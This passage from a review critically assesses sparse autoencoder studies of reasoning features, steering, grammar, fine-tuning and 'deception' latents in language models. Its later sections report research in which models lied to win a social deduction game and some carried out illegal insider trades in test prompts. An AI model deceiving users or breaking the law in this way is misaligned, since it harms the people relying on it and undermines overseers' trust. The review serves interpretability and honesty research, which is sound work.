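The evidence for better reasoning is weaker. The largest gain, 13.4 points on AIME, is four problems. Even if steering fixed four problems and broke none, a result at least that lopsided would have a probability of 0.125 by chance under a sign test, and this latent was the best of ten. The gains on MATH-500 partly reflect selection, since the researchers had chosen nine of the latents because they did well on it. GPQA is the fairest test, and six of the seven published latents raised accuracy there by one to four points. Galichin and colleagues compared these scores with the unsteered model's, not with scores from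 steering along random latents, so the comparison doesn't show how unusual such gains are.

Latent 61104 gave the largest gain on AIME while shortening the reasoning on every benchmark, so longer reasoning is not in itself a sign of better reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found something similar in the full R1 model, where accuracy on each problem falls once the reasoning passes an optimal length.

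*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) nevertheless cites the results as direct evidence that sparse features can expose a model's internal reasoning mechanisms. Of the four claims used in this reference, the results support association with certain words and control over the length of the output. They leave sufficiency and use untested, because the steering pushed the latents far above their natural range.

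### Did training for reasoning create these latents?

Galichin and colleagues also asked whether the latents exist before a model learns to reason at length. They trained an SAE on ordinary text in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, then continued training it after switching to the reasoning model, to R1's reasoning as the text, or to both. They counted a latent as present if a direction in the new dictionary's decoder had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the latent's decoder direction.

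None of the 46 latents appeared in the base model's dictionary, and none appeared after switching to the reasoning model without changing the input. When the base model was given R1's reasoning as input, 4% appeared. Changing both the model and the input made 60% or 51% appear, depending on which was changed first. Galichin and colleagues conclude that the latents emerge only when a model is trained for reasoning.

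This is useful evidence against the simplest word-detector explanation. A base model processing R1's output encounters "wait" and "alternatively" constantly, yet its SAE learned almost none of the same directions. However, at least 40% of the latents were missing even with the right model and text, so the cosine test fails to find many latents that should be there. The researchers also acknowledge that training may rotate a direction, in which case the base model could represent the same thing along a different vector and the test would miss it.

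It is unclear how much of the variance in the activations the dictionary explains. The conference version of the paper (Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) reports 84.2%, while the extended version reports 68.5% at nearly the same sparsity.

### Steering towards a chosen strategy

Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026) aimed for finer control in *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*. They defined five strategies: restating the problem, planning a subtask, backtracking, verifying a result by another method, and exploring a hypothesis. They trained their own SAEs on the last layers of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and Qwen3-8B.

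The search selects latents by their effect on the model's output, regardless of when they are active. As Arad and colleagues had done, they worked out which words each latent's decoder direction promotes, and kept latents that strongly promoted at least two keywords for a strategy. They then steered with each of these latents on 50 partly finished solutions and asked a language model whether the steered continuation showed the strategy more clearly than the unsteered one. For each strategy, they chose the latent for which the answer was most often yes.

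The table shows how often four methods succeeded on new solutions, averaged over the five strategies and both models. Three language models judged each case by majority vote, and their judgments matched human judgments 82% of the time.

| Method | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Raising the scores of the keywords | 41% | 49% |
| Inserting a written instruction into the reasoning | 43% | 51% |
| Steering with a dense direction | 62% | 72% |
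| Steering with one SAE latent | 76% | 87% |

Fang and colleagues cite the gap between the top and bottom rows as evidence that the latents encode strategies rather than words. In one example, raising the score of "another" only made the model write that it would check "another value", while steering with the latent made it look for a different approach.

The choice of layer weakens this argument. After the last layer, a model only has to multiply the activation by its output matrix $U$ to score the possible next tokens. Leaving out a final rescaling, steering there changes the scores to

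$$U^{\top}(h + \alpha d_j) = U^{\top}h + \alpha\,U^{\top}d_j$$

The term $\alpha\,U^{\top}d_j$ is the same at every step, so steering raises the scores of some words and lowers those of others by fixed amounts. This is like raising the keywords' scores, but it covers the whole vocabulary. It can change the model's strategy because the model reads the words it has already written. Fang and colleagues also found effective latents at earlier layers of Qwen3-8B, from about layer 20 of 36, where the model still has more to compute, but they didn't report the keyword comparison separately for those layers.

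Their study also used ReasonScore to choose the same number of latents from their own dictionaries. Of these, 33% could control a strategy in the Llama-based model and 27% in Qwen3-8B, compared with 61% and 52% of the latents chosen by their effect on keywords. This matches the results for other behaviours, where a latent's activity poorly predicted the effect of editing it. However, a test at the last layer favours a method based on output words.

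The control has some practical value. Fang and colleagues collected wrong answers, added "wait" to make the model continue, and steered it towards a strategy that a separate classifier had selected. Steering corrected about seven percentage points more of the answers than adding "wait" alone. For the Llama-based model on MATH-500, the share corrected rose from 21% to 33%. The test included only wrong answers, so it doesn't show how many right answers the same steering would turn into wrong ones.

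*Thinking vs. NoThinking* (Cheng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared the behaviour of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with and without its chain of thought, using an SAE trained separately for each mode. In the thinking mode, one latent was especially active on calculations and phrases such as "Wait, let's see". In the non-thinking mode, the most active latent responded mainly to mathematical formatting. Because the SAEs were trained separately, some of the differences in activity could come from them rather than from the model.

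The researchers also suppressed the three most active latents in the thinking mode, one at a time. The model's output became more repetitive and up to 454% longer, and the model almost never put its answer in the required box. The researchers interpret this as a sign that reasoning depends on fragile coordination between a few latents. A simpler explanation is that the edits damaged the model generally. These were the most active latents in the dictionary, so suppressing one is a large edit. Comparing it with an equally large edit elsewhere would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

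### Adding a few words to ordinary text

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, George Ma and colleagues directly tested whether such latents respond to reasoning or to its usual wording. They required a genuine reasoning feature to be much more active on reasoning than on other text, to stay inactive on non-reasoning text that contains typical reasoning phrases, and to stay active when someone rewords the reasoning without changing its content.

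The study covers 22 configurations, each a combination of model, layer, set of reasoning texts and ranking method. Fourteen use Gemma Scope 2, two use Galichin and colleagues' dictionary, and the rest use Gemma Scope or Llama Scope. The reasoning texts were either solutions to mathematics problems or worked answers to general questions, and the comparison texts came from the Pile. The researchers cut all the texts into pieces of 64 tokens, ranked latents by Cohen's $d$, and in most configurations kept the top 100.

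For each of these candidates, they found the words and short phrases on which it was most active. They inserted a few of these into the ordinary text, for example three words at the start, and measured how much the latent's activation rose. They called an effect large if $d$ was at least 0.8 and small if it was between 0.2 and 0.5. They classified each latent by the insertion method that had the strongest effect.

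In the 14 main configurations, 45% to 90% of the candidates responded at least slightly. For one layer of each model, the table lists the percentage of candidates that showed a large effect, then the percentage that showed any effect.

| Model and dictionary | Mathematics | General questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, Gemma Scope 2 | 23 / 45 | 33 / 56 |
| Gemma 3 4B, Gemma Scope 2 | 63 / 90 | 47 / 78 |
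| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, Galichin and colleagues | 46 / 77 | 25 / 59 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Llama Scope | 37 / 83 | 26 / 67 |
| Gemma 2 9B, Gemma Scope | 8 / 46 | 6 / 43 |
| Gemma 2 2B, Gemma Scope | 2 / 56 | 1 / 43 |

The average effect sizes are more informative than these percentages because the threshold for a small effect is low. In the main configurations, inserting the words raised the candidate latents' activation by an average of 0.52 to 1.47 standard deviations. The original difference between reasoning and ordinary text was 0.68 to 1.04 standard deviations, so a few words were often enough to reproduce the full difference that had made these latents look like reasoning features.

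The ranking method probably contributed to this, because it used each latent's highest value in a text, and a single word can produce that value. Ma and colleagues repeated the search in one configuration using AUROC and a measure of how often each latent was active, and found even more word-driven latents (95% and 96%). But both measures were also based on the highest value in each text.

### Searching for counterexamples

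Ma and colleagues examined up to 20 candidates in each configuration that did not respond to inserted words. They gave Gemini 3 Pro, a language model from Google, the texts on which a latent was active and had it guess what the latent detects. Gemini then wrote non-reasoning text that fitted its guess, and reworded the original reasoning to avoid the guessed pattern. The non-reasoning text counted as a counterexample if it brought the latent to at least half of its highest value on the original reasoning, and the reworded reasoning counted if it kept the latent below 5% of that value. The procedure ended after three counterexamples of each kind or ten rounds, whichever came first.

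None of the 248 latents examined in the main configurations met the criteria. Gemini classified 236 of them with high confidence as tracking something other than reasoning. Many responded to phrases used to introduce a plan, such as "Let's break down", and others to formal openings such as "We are given". Another 117 latents from the Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 dictionaries failed to meet the criteria.

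This is good evidence that the usual contrast between reasoning and ordinary text produces poor candidates for reasoning features. It is less clear what a failure implies about a single latent, because ten rounds of deliberate attempts could probably find a few exceptions to almost any latent, including ones whose labels nobody disputes. Running the same procedure on a well-established latent, such as one for Chinese text, would show how demanding the procedure is. Gemini also both wrote the counterexamples and gave the final verdict.

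The result does not directly refute Galichin and colleagues either. Ma and colleagues used their dictionary but re-ranked its latents by Cohen's $d$, so the candidates weren't necessarily among the original 46. All 40 candidates they examined from that dictionary failed, 33 of them with high confidence. The obvious next step is to run the same tests on the 46 published latents.

A small steering experiment used the three highest-ranked latents for mathematics at layer 22 of Gemma 3 12B, with the same formula and strength that Galichin and colleagues used.

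| Latent steered | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

Ma and colleagues describe the changes as minimal or negative, but steering with two of the latents lowered the model's GPQA score by 18 and 24 points. Both scores fell below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the steered model probably often failed to produce a usable answer. This looks more like general disruption than a test of whether the latents represent reasoning. The results do show that the steering gains in the R1-based model don't extend to whichever latents score highest in another model.

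### Why a sparse code might keep the word and lose the reasoning

Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect this outcome. Suppose that the activation during reasoning has two parts:

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

The direction $v_1$ stands for a fixed cue such as the word "wait", and $a$ is its strength. The vector $g$ stands for everything that varies between pieces of reasoning, such as the content and order of the steps. It is random and spread evenly over $k-1$ other directions, with an average squared length of 1, so the varied part contributes $b^2$ on average.

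Now describe $h$ with a sparse code $z$, using a perfect dictionary $W$ that contains exactly these $k$ perpendicular directions. The code minimises

$$\lVert h - Wz\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1$$

where $\lVert z\rVert_1$ is the sum of the sizes of the code's entries. Because the directions are perpendicular, each entry can be solved separately. If $x_i$ is the component of $h$ along direction $i$, the best entry is

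$$z_i = \text{sign}(x_i)\,\max\left(|x_i| - \tfrac{\lambda}{2},\ 0\right)$$

Every component loses $\lambda/2$, and any component smaller than that disappears. The cue is a single large component, so it loses little. The varied part consists of many small ones, each with a standard deviation of $b/\sqrt{k-1}$, which shrinks as the number of directions grows. What matters is the cutoff measured in these standard deviations:

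$$u = \frac{\lambda/2}{b/\sqrt{k-1}} = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

The theorem states that the average squared size of the varied part that survives in the code is at most

$$b^2\,\Psi(u), \qquad \Psi(u) = \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}$$

If $b = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.2$, the cutoff is 0.1, and a cue with strength 1 keeps 0.9 of its value however large $k$ is. With 100 varied directions, each component has a standard deviation of 0.1, which gives $u = 1$ and a bound of about 0.48. With 900 directions, the standard deviation is 0.033, $u$ is 3, and the bound is about 0.003. A formula in the proof gives the exact averages, which are lower, at about 0.15 and 0.0004. The varied part has the same total size in both cases, but it almost vanishes from the code in the second because nearly all of its components fall below the cutoff.

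By this argument, a dictionary can contain every direction involved in reasoning and still produce a code that consists almost entirely of the cue. Real SAEs may behave differently if they don't meet the argument's assumptions. If some patterns of reasoning recur often, the varied part isn't spread evenly, and an SAE could learn a direction for each common pattern. The argument also assumes a penalty on the sum of the latents' values. Galichin and colleagues' SAE used this kind of penalty, but Gemma Scope penalises the number of active latents instead.

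For a TopK rule, which keeps the $K$ largest entries, Ma and colleagues prove a different bound on the surviving share:

$$\frac{K}{k-1}\bigl(2\log(2(k-1)) + 2\bigr)$$

With $K = 50$, as in Fang and colleagues' SAEs, this comes to 0.94 for 900 varied directions, which rules out almost nothing, and to more than 1 for 100 directions, which rules out nothing. The theorem is therefore a possible explanation for the experimental results, and Ma and colleagues present it only as motivation for the experiments.

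### Good reasoning or a finished answer?

Surface properties other than words can also mislead a search for reasoning features. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) tried to separate good reasoning from bad. They selected 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward solutions from reinforcement learning, a form of training that gives each attempt a numerical reward. They then trained an SAE with 16,384 latents on Llama 3.1 8B's activations for these texts.

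A selected group of latents separated the two sets well. The silhouette score, which is close to 0 when two groups overlap and 1 when they are completely distinct, was 0.79 for these latents and 0.005 for the whole dictionary. But the researchers had picked these latents because they separated the same texts.

Nagilla and colleagues then checked what else differed between the texts. Nearly all of the high-reward solutions (99%) had a boxed final answer, compared with 69% of the low-reward ones, and they were more than twice as long. A classifier that used only length, the presence of a boxed answer and whether the reasoning section was closed had an AUROC of 0.70. One that counted words and phrases reached about 0.84, without access to the model's activations. They conclude that the latents mostly reflect whether a solution is complete. The evidence supports the broader claim that the text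 alone is enough to tell the groups apart. The first classifier's AUROC varied widely between test splits, with a spread of 0.20, so it is uncertain how much of the difference is due to completeness.

They repeated the analysis with a released Llama Scope SAE, and it did not separate the sets. Its silhouette score was 0.012, and even the 50 latents that differed most between the sets reached only 0.02. So not every dictionary for this model reveals the separation. The released SAE may still contain relevant information. The silhouette score is low unless the sets form distinct clusters, but a probe can combine many latents that each differ slightly between them.

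### What could survive these tests

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria are strict. A latent that responds both to "wait" and to an actual change of approach would fail even though it carries some information about reasoning. The tests also use 64-token pieces of text that the model reads, so a latent that tracks the model's plan over hundreds of tokens as it writes might not show up.

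Reasoning could also be spread over many latents, none of which tracks it alone. The theorem would predict this if the penalty were weak enough for the varied part to remain. The tests of individual latents can't detect such a group, but a set of latents can be jointly responsible for a behaviour, as the agreement latents in Pythia-70M are.

The results for Gemma 2 are a partial exception to the word-based account. In the 9B model, inserted words raised the candidates' activations by less than 0.3 standard deviations on average, compared with at least 0.5 in the main configurations, and few candidates responded strongly. None of the 40 latents examined there met the criteria, but the counterexamples involved broader properties, such as a formal academic style. Ma and colleagues didn't establish why the older models differ, and the language model, the SAE and the layer all changed at once.

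Steering a latent that only tracks a word can still affect the model's reasoning. If steering makes the model write "wait" more often, the model may then go back and find a mistake, using an ability it already had. Banning the ten words harmed the R1-based model, so their presence affects what follows. Such a latent would control reasoning in a practical sense, but it would be wrong to describe it as the place where the model represents doubt or reflection.

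Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcome to Representation*, avoid starting from words. They score a latent by its effect on whether the final answer is right. For each token $a_t$ in a solution, they calculate how a small change in the latent would alter the token's log-probability, then weight this by $A_t$, an estimate of how much the token improved the outcome:

$$\sum_t A_t\,\frac{\partial \log p(a_t)}{\partial f_{t,j}}$$

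The method averages this slope over values between a baseline and the latent's observed value, then multiplies the average by the difference between those two values, much as the refined version of attribution patching does. It gives high scores to latents that help the model succeed, which is closer to what most people mean by a reasoning feature. It could still give a high score to a latent for "wait" if writing the word tends to lead to right answers, so its candidates would also need the word-insertion test.

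### Backtracking without a sparse autoencoder

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, studied the same kinds of behaviour with dense directions. They compared five reasoning models distilled from R1 with five ordinary models on 100 tasks. The reasoning models averaged 27.6 sentences per response, compared with 14.4 for the ordinary models, and used a larger share of their sentences to backtrack, express uncertainty and test examples. The ordinary models used a larger share to add knowledge. These differences are a reason to look for directions tied to particular behaviours rather than to reasoning as a whole.

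Fang and colleagues used this approach for the dense steering in their comparison. They had a language model label the strategies in a set of solutions, then built each steering direction from the difference between activations with and without the strategy. The table shows how often each method made backtracking clearer.

| Model and benchmark | Dense direction | SAE latent |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, AIME | 67% | 69% |
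| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, GPQA | 61% | 78% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME | 55% | 78% |
| Qwen3-8B, GPQA | 80% | 81% |

The SAE latent did much better in two of the four comparisons and about equally well in the others. Controlling backtracking therefore doesn't require an SAE, which makes it the best-supported of the positive findings about reasoning. But the dense directions are as ambiguous as the latents. Sentences in which a model backtracks contain more words like "wait", so the average difference between activations will reflect those words too.

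Fang and colleagues also deliberately steered strongly, starting each latent at a high strength and lowering it until the model stopped repeating itself. To test whether a model relies on such a direction, researchers could pair similar points in its reasoning, one where it then changed its approach and one where it did not, and swap only the direction's natural values between them. If the swap changed whether the model backtracked before it had written "wait" or a similar word, the result could no longer be explained by a direction that only detects such words.

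## What other behaviour has been traced, and did those accounts hold?

Researchers have also used SAEs to study grammar, calendar arithmetic, recovery from steering, fine-tuning and deception. The evidence is strongest for grammar, where swapping natural feature values between matched sentences reproduced nearly all of the behaviour. It is weakest for deception, where several findings depend on what a machine-written label means.

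### Choosing between "is" and "are"

Che and Li tested the 147 agreement latents that Samuel Marks and colleagues (2024) had annotated in Pythia-70M as a single set, spread over the outputs of all six layers. The published test sentences used the same twenty groups of nouns as the sentences the annotations were based on, and 113 of the 120 test items repeated earlier content, so Che and Li couldn't rely on them. They built 88 new noun groups, used 30 to develop the test, and made 232 sentence pairs from the other 58.

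The table shows how strongly the model preferred the singular verb, measured as the difference between the raw scores (logits) of the two verb forms.

| Sentence that the model reads | Values of the 147 latents | Preference for the singular verb |
|---|---|---|
| Plural | Its own | −3.21 |
| Plural | From the singular sentence | +3.71 |
| Singular | Its own | +4.10 |
| Singular | From the plural sentence | −2.85 |

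Swapping the latents' values therefore nearly swapped the preferences, so installation and removal both scored about 0.95. Individual pairs behaved much like the average, and after installation the model preferred the singular verb in 229 of the 232 pairs.

Che and Li also edited random sets with the same number of latents and similar firing rates, this time using average values for each class. Editing the random sets changed the preference by only 0.28 to 0.65. These edits were about half as large as those to the agreement latents, but that difference is far too small to explain the gap in effect.

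The rescue score of 0.88 applies to a smaller part of the behaviour. Che and Li lowered the preference from 4.10 to 2.89 by editing 60 annotated latents in the model's input layer. Restoring the 147 latents brought it back to 3.95. The initial drop was only about a sixth of the full difference between singular and plural sentences, so this test shows that most of that sixth passes through the latents.

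### Two ways to write a value back

These scores depend on how the new values enter the model. Che and Li's main method changes the residual stream along the decoder directions. If $f_j$ is the current value of latent $j$, $f_j^*$ is the desired one and $S$ is the set of latents, then

$$h' = h + \sum_{j \in S} (f_j^* - f_j)\,d_j$$

Running the encoder on $h'$ does not return exactly the desired values. The directions overlap, so adding one latent's direction can also change the encoder's readings of other latents. Che and Li's alternative method searches for a change $\delta$ that makes every reading almost exactly right:

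$$\max_{j \in S}\,\lvert f_j(h+\delta) - f_j^* \rvert \le 0.001$$

| | Along the decoder directions | Matched to the encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Installation | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Removal | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Rescue | 0.88 | 0.56 |

The method that sets the latents more accurately is worse at reproducing the behaviour. Later layers take the residual stream as input, not the encoder's output, and many different changes to the stream produce the same latent values. The set averages about 25 latents per layer, while each activation in Pythia-70M has 512 numbers, so two edits can produce the same values for all 25 latents and still differ in much of the rest of the activation.

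Counting only how often the model preferred the right verb would have missed this difference, because both methods produced that preference in almost every pair. Because of this difference, the high installation and rescue scores are evidence only about adding these decoder directions, not about every way of setting the latent values. The evidence that the model uses the latents depends less on the method, since removal scored above 0.95 with both.

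### Days and months on a circle

The calendar findings concern a feature that no single direction can represent. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Joshua Engels and colleagues used SAEs for GPT-2 to find circular arrangements of the days of the week and the months of the year. If Monday is day 0 and Sunday is day 6, a circle places day $k$ at

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi k}{7},\ \sin\frac{2\pi k}{7}\right)$$

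Moving forward by $m$ days is then a rotation through $2\pi m/7$, even when the answer falls in the next week. The first coordinate is about 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday, so a researcher who examined only that direction could not tell the two days apart. Several latents can represent the circle together if each covers part of it, but their separate labels might not reveal how they fit together.

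Engels and colleagues then intervened on circular representations in two larger models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, while the models did calendar arithmetic. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) cite these interventions as evidence that the models compute with the whole subspace rather than any one direction in it.

The results in Mistral and Llama don't depend on the SAE that revealed GPT-2's circles, because an SAE trained on GPT-2 doesn't work on their activations. The circles are therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one SAE. However, the same team discovered the circles and ran the interventions, whereas outsiders tested the agreement latents.

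### Recovering from steering

Large models sometimes stop partway through an off-topic reply and start again, even while a researcher is still steering them. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* measured this using 38 requests for explanations, such as how to calculate a probability. The researchers steered each reply with an unrelated latent, and another language model marked any explicit restarts and scored each attempt for relevance. In one example, a latent for body positions made Llama 3.3 70B explain probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down. The model then wrote that it had made a mistake before giving a mostly relevant answer.

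Llama 3.3 70B restarted and improved its answer in 3.8% of 4,877 steered replies. The rate was below 1% in Llama 3.1 8B and three Gemma 2 models. None of the 7,892 unsteered replies contained a restart. Steering with dense directions built from Wikipedia text produced a similar rate of 3.6%, so the behaviour doesn't depend on SAE latents.

The evidence for the mechanism comes from the 26 latents mentioned earlier, which belong to Goodfire's dictionary for this model. The researchers found them by comparing replies paired with the right question and replies paired with the wrong one. Setting these latents to zero lowered the rate of successful restarts from 3.8% to 2.8%, or from roughly 185 replies to 136. Setting the matched random latents to zero gave a rate of 4.2%. On 20 new prompts, zeroing the 26 latents reduced the rate by 30% to 45%. This is good evidence that the latents contribute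 to successful restarts, but most of the restarts still happened without them.

It's less clear that the 26 latents detect interference inside the model. The researchers copied the openings of off-topic replies into new runs without steering. The model restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of these runs, compared with 2% to 3% of matched runs with steering. About 95% of its corrections succeeded without steering, compared with 50% with steering. Reading its own off-topic text is therefore enough to make the model restart, so the latents might be responding only to such text.

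Relevant text already on the page accounts for only about half of the improvement after a restart. Continuations under steering averaged 8.7 out of 100 for relevance with no earlier text to follow, 30.4 after an on-topic passage of matched length, and 54.5 in the text that naturally followed a correction. The rest of the improvement could come from some internal resistance, or from the correction being more useful context than an ordinary passage.

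The researchers originally called the latents "off-topic detectors". They dropped the name after comments from reviewers, partly because about half of the latents were more active on relevant replies than on irrelevant ones.

### What fine-tuning changes

Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, used Gemma Scope 2 to compare a model before and after extra training. Chopra trained four copies of the chat version of Gemma 3 1B, one each on logical inference, school mathematics, refusing harmful requests, and calling software tools. Chopra then applied the original model's SAEs to the activations of the original and each trained copy on the same text.

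The table shows the cosine similarity between the two models after training on 2,000 examples. The latents come from the largest dictionary, which has 262,144 per layer.

| Training task | Activations, layer 7 | Activations, layer 22 | Latents, layer 7 | Latents, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 0.996 | 0.960 | 0.874 | 0.557 |
| School mathematics | 0.996 | 0.968 | 0.894 | 0.708 |
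| Refusing harmful requests | 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.898 | 0.707 |

After fine-tuning, the activations look almost unchanged, but the latents change considerably, especially in the late layer. The pattern also held for tool calling and for smaller dictionaries. Chopra interprets this as a sign that fine-tuning changes narrow parts of the model's internal space, which comparing whole activations would miss.

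There is a simpler explanation for at least some of the gap. Suppose that each activation is the sum of a part $c$, which is the same for every input, and a part $u$ that carries the information about the text. If the constant part makes up 90% of the squared length and is perpendicular to the rest, and training changes $u$ to $u'$ without altering its length, the similarity between the activations is

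$$0.9 + 0.1\cos(u, u')$$

A high similarity between raw activations does not establish that little has changed. If, hypothetically, a constant part made up 90% of each activation's squared length, a similarity of 0.96 would mean that the informative parts had a similarity of only 0.6. An SAE can subtract the constant part before it computes its latents, so the latents could differ this much even if the change were spread over the whole informative part. Thresholds can make the latents differ even more, because a tiny change can switch a latent off. Comparing fine-tuning with random changes of the same size would show how much of the drop in similarity is due to the SAE.

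Chopra next looked for the main directions of change and the latents they switch on or off. A language model sorted Neuronpedia's descriptions of those latents into seven categories, such as safety, reasoning and code. Chopra concludes that safety training affects early layers disproportionately, and that every kind of training also disturbs some unrelated features.

The similarity figures don't support the claim that safety training has a special effect. At layer 7, training the model to refuse changed the latents slightly less than the other two tasks in the table did. The support must therefore come from the directions of change and the categories, and the categories depend on machine-written descriptions. The method also shows only association. Reversing the change in one group of latents and checking whether the newly trained behaviour disappears would test whether that group contributes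 to the behaviour.

### "Deception" latents and claims of experience

*Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt, 2025) examines when models claim to have experiences. De Lucena and Rosenblatt also worked on the study of resistance to steering. The three researchers told seven commercial models to focus on their own focusing in a continuous loop, then asked what the direct subjective experience was, if any. The models reported an experience in 66% to 100% of trials. With three control prompts, six of the seven almost never reported one. The exception, Claude 4 Opus, reported an experience in every trial that had no opening prompt.

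Berg and colleagues then steered Llama 3.3 70B with latents from Goodfire's dictionary whose labels mentioned deception or role-play. After the self-focusing prompt, they asked the model whether it was conscious at that moment. It answered yes in 96% of 50 trials when they turned down two to four of the latents together, and in 16% when they turned them up. The researchers suggest that models may be role-playing when they deny having experiences, rather than when they claim to have them.

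The steering clearly controls the answer. Turning the latents down produced no claims of experience after any of the control prompts, so the steering doesn't just push the model towards "yes". Berg and colleagues also found that turning the latents down did not make the model more willing to produce content that chat training discourages, such as violence and self-harm. The steering therefore probably doesn't remove the effects of safety training in general.

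The evidence that the latents represent honesty is weaker. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions, the model answered truthfully 44% of the time with the latents turned down and 20% with them turned up. Both figures come from edited versions of the model, and turning latents up can damage answers for many reasons. Steering with unrelated latents at the same strengths would help show whether the difference is specific to these latents.

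The sample replies suggest another explanation for the denials. With the latents turned up, the model said it was maintaining an "illusion of awareness" and called its words a fabrication. Steering may have made the model write about deception, and a statement that its awareness is an illusion would count as a denial, whatever the model represents about itself. It would help to know whether the latents are active when the unsteered model denies having experiences, as they should be if those denials are a kind of deception.

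### Checking the denials with probes

In *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, Kaiser and Enderby (2026) studied the same issue without an SAE. They trained probes to predict the true answer to yes/no questions, including when the model was told to give a fixed answer regardless of the truth. They then applied the probes to about 50 questions on whether the model is conscious or has experiences.

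The table shows how a self-focusing prompt similar to the one Berg and colleagues used changed the average results. The columns give the model's probability of answering "yes" to questions about itself, the probe's probability that "yes" is the true answer, and the model's probability of answering "yes" to the same questions about humans.

| Model | "Yes" about itself | Probe, about itself | "Yes" about humans |
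|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.22 → 0.45 | 0.20 → 0.22 | 0.96 → 0.62 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.05 → 0.31 | 0.11 → 0.05 | 0.96 → 0.68 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.09 → 0.16 | 0.15 → 0.27 | 0.87 → 0.85 |

The prompt made the models more likely to claim experiences, as Berg and colleagues had found. But in Llama and Qwen the probe's estimate barely changed, and the models also became much less sure that humans are conscious. Some of the effect may therefore be general confusion. Most of the increase in these claims came from a few questions, such as whether the model can attend to its own mental states.

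The probes gave no clear sign that the usual denials are untruthful. They could have missed an untruthful denial, but the best probe did detect another kind of false denial. When models denied knowing about topics such as fraud and hacking, which they very probably do know about, this probe indicated that the true answer was "yes". Two other kinds of probe failed this test.

This counts against the idea that models are hiding a belief that they are conscious. It doesn't directly contradict the steering result, because Kaiser and Enderby tested other models and did not steer with the latents. They suggest that steering might change what the model represents as true about itself rather than stop it from lying. Running their probe on Llama 3.3 70B during steering would test this.

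Other researchers would need to rebuild part of the original set-up. Goodfire has deprecated the interface that Berg and colleagues used, according to a February 2026 notice on the company's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*. The SAE's weights have been available to download, but researchers using them would have to match the steering strengths to the interface's scale.

Neither a model's claim of experience nor its denial is good evidence about whether it has experience, whatever the latents do. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) looked for the source of such statements in the training data of two families of small open models, Pythia and OLMo 2. Standard denials of consciousness were almost absent from the pretraining text but common in the much smaller set of example conversations used for chat training. Šekrst argues that a denial the developers trained into a model is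 no better evidence than a trained claim of experience would be.

### Lying without the "deception" latents

DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, tested whether latents labelled as deception track or control actual lies. They adapted a party game in which the model secretly leads one side. The other players ask which side it is on, and a truthful answer would probably lose it the game. All 38 models they tested lied at least once.

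They examined some of these lies with Gemma Scope. Four latents with labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "falsehoods in political speech" were inactive in most of the examples, but one labelled as secrecy in interactions was reliably active.

In Llama 3.3 70B, they steered with more than 100 latents that Goodfire's labels linked to deception. The model kept lying about its side in the game whether they turned the latents fully up or fully down. Berg and colleagues' latents include one with the same label as one of these, "tactical deception and misdirection methods". It is probably the same latent, since both teams used Goodfire's dictionary for this model. If so, the latent can help to change the model's answers about consciousness without controlling whether it lies to win a game.

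Adjusting other latents, which were labelled as being about bananas, did stop the model from mentioning bananas, so the steering tool evidently worked.

DeLeeuw and colleagues describe their results as preliminary and report few numbers for the steering. The game prompt also told the model to play ruthlessly and care only about winning. A false statement in the game is arguably part of the role the user assigned, so the latents might behave differently when a model misleads the user. The result is still a useful test of the labels, because most people would expect a general deception latent to activate on a plain lie.

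Ignoring labels and comparing all the latents on 149 prompts about insider trading worked better. The overall pattern separated replies that made the illegal trade from refusals. But the latents that differed most concerned quantity fields, securities regulation, financial transactions and trading code. These differences may reflect the wording of the prompts and replies rather than any decision to break the law.

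### What a machine-written label establishes

A label such as "deception" is at best evidence that a latent is associated with the texts used to label it. Those texts may be *about* deception, such as news reports on misinformation, without being deceptive. A model can falsely claim to be on the winning side without mentioning deception, which could explain why the Gemma Scope latents were inactive.

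As Arad and colleagues' comparisons suggested, a latent's label can also be a poor guide to what steering it will do. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen studied a Qwen-Scope latent labelled as an AI's disclaimer about itself. Without steering, the chat version of Qwen3-1.7B gave such disclaimers in 87.5% of its replies to questions about its identity. Turning the latent up moderately replaced many of the disclaimers with replies in the voice of a contemplative philosopher, only a minority of which were fully coherent. Turning it up further eliminated the disclaimers. In Gemma 2 2B, turning a similar latent down produced a cleaner change, from disclaimers to a collective "we".

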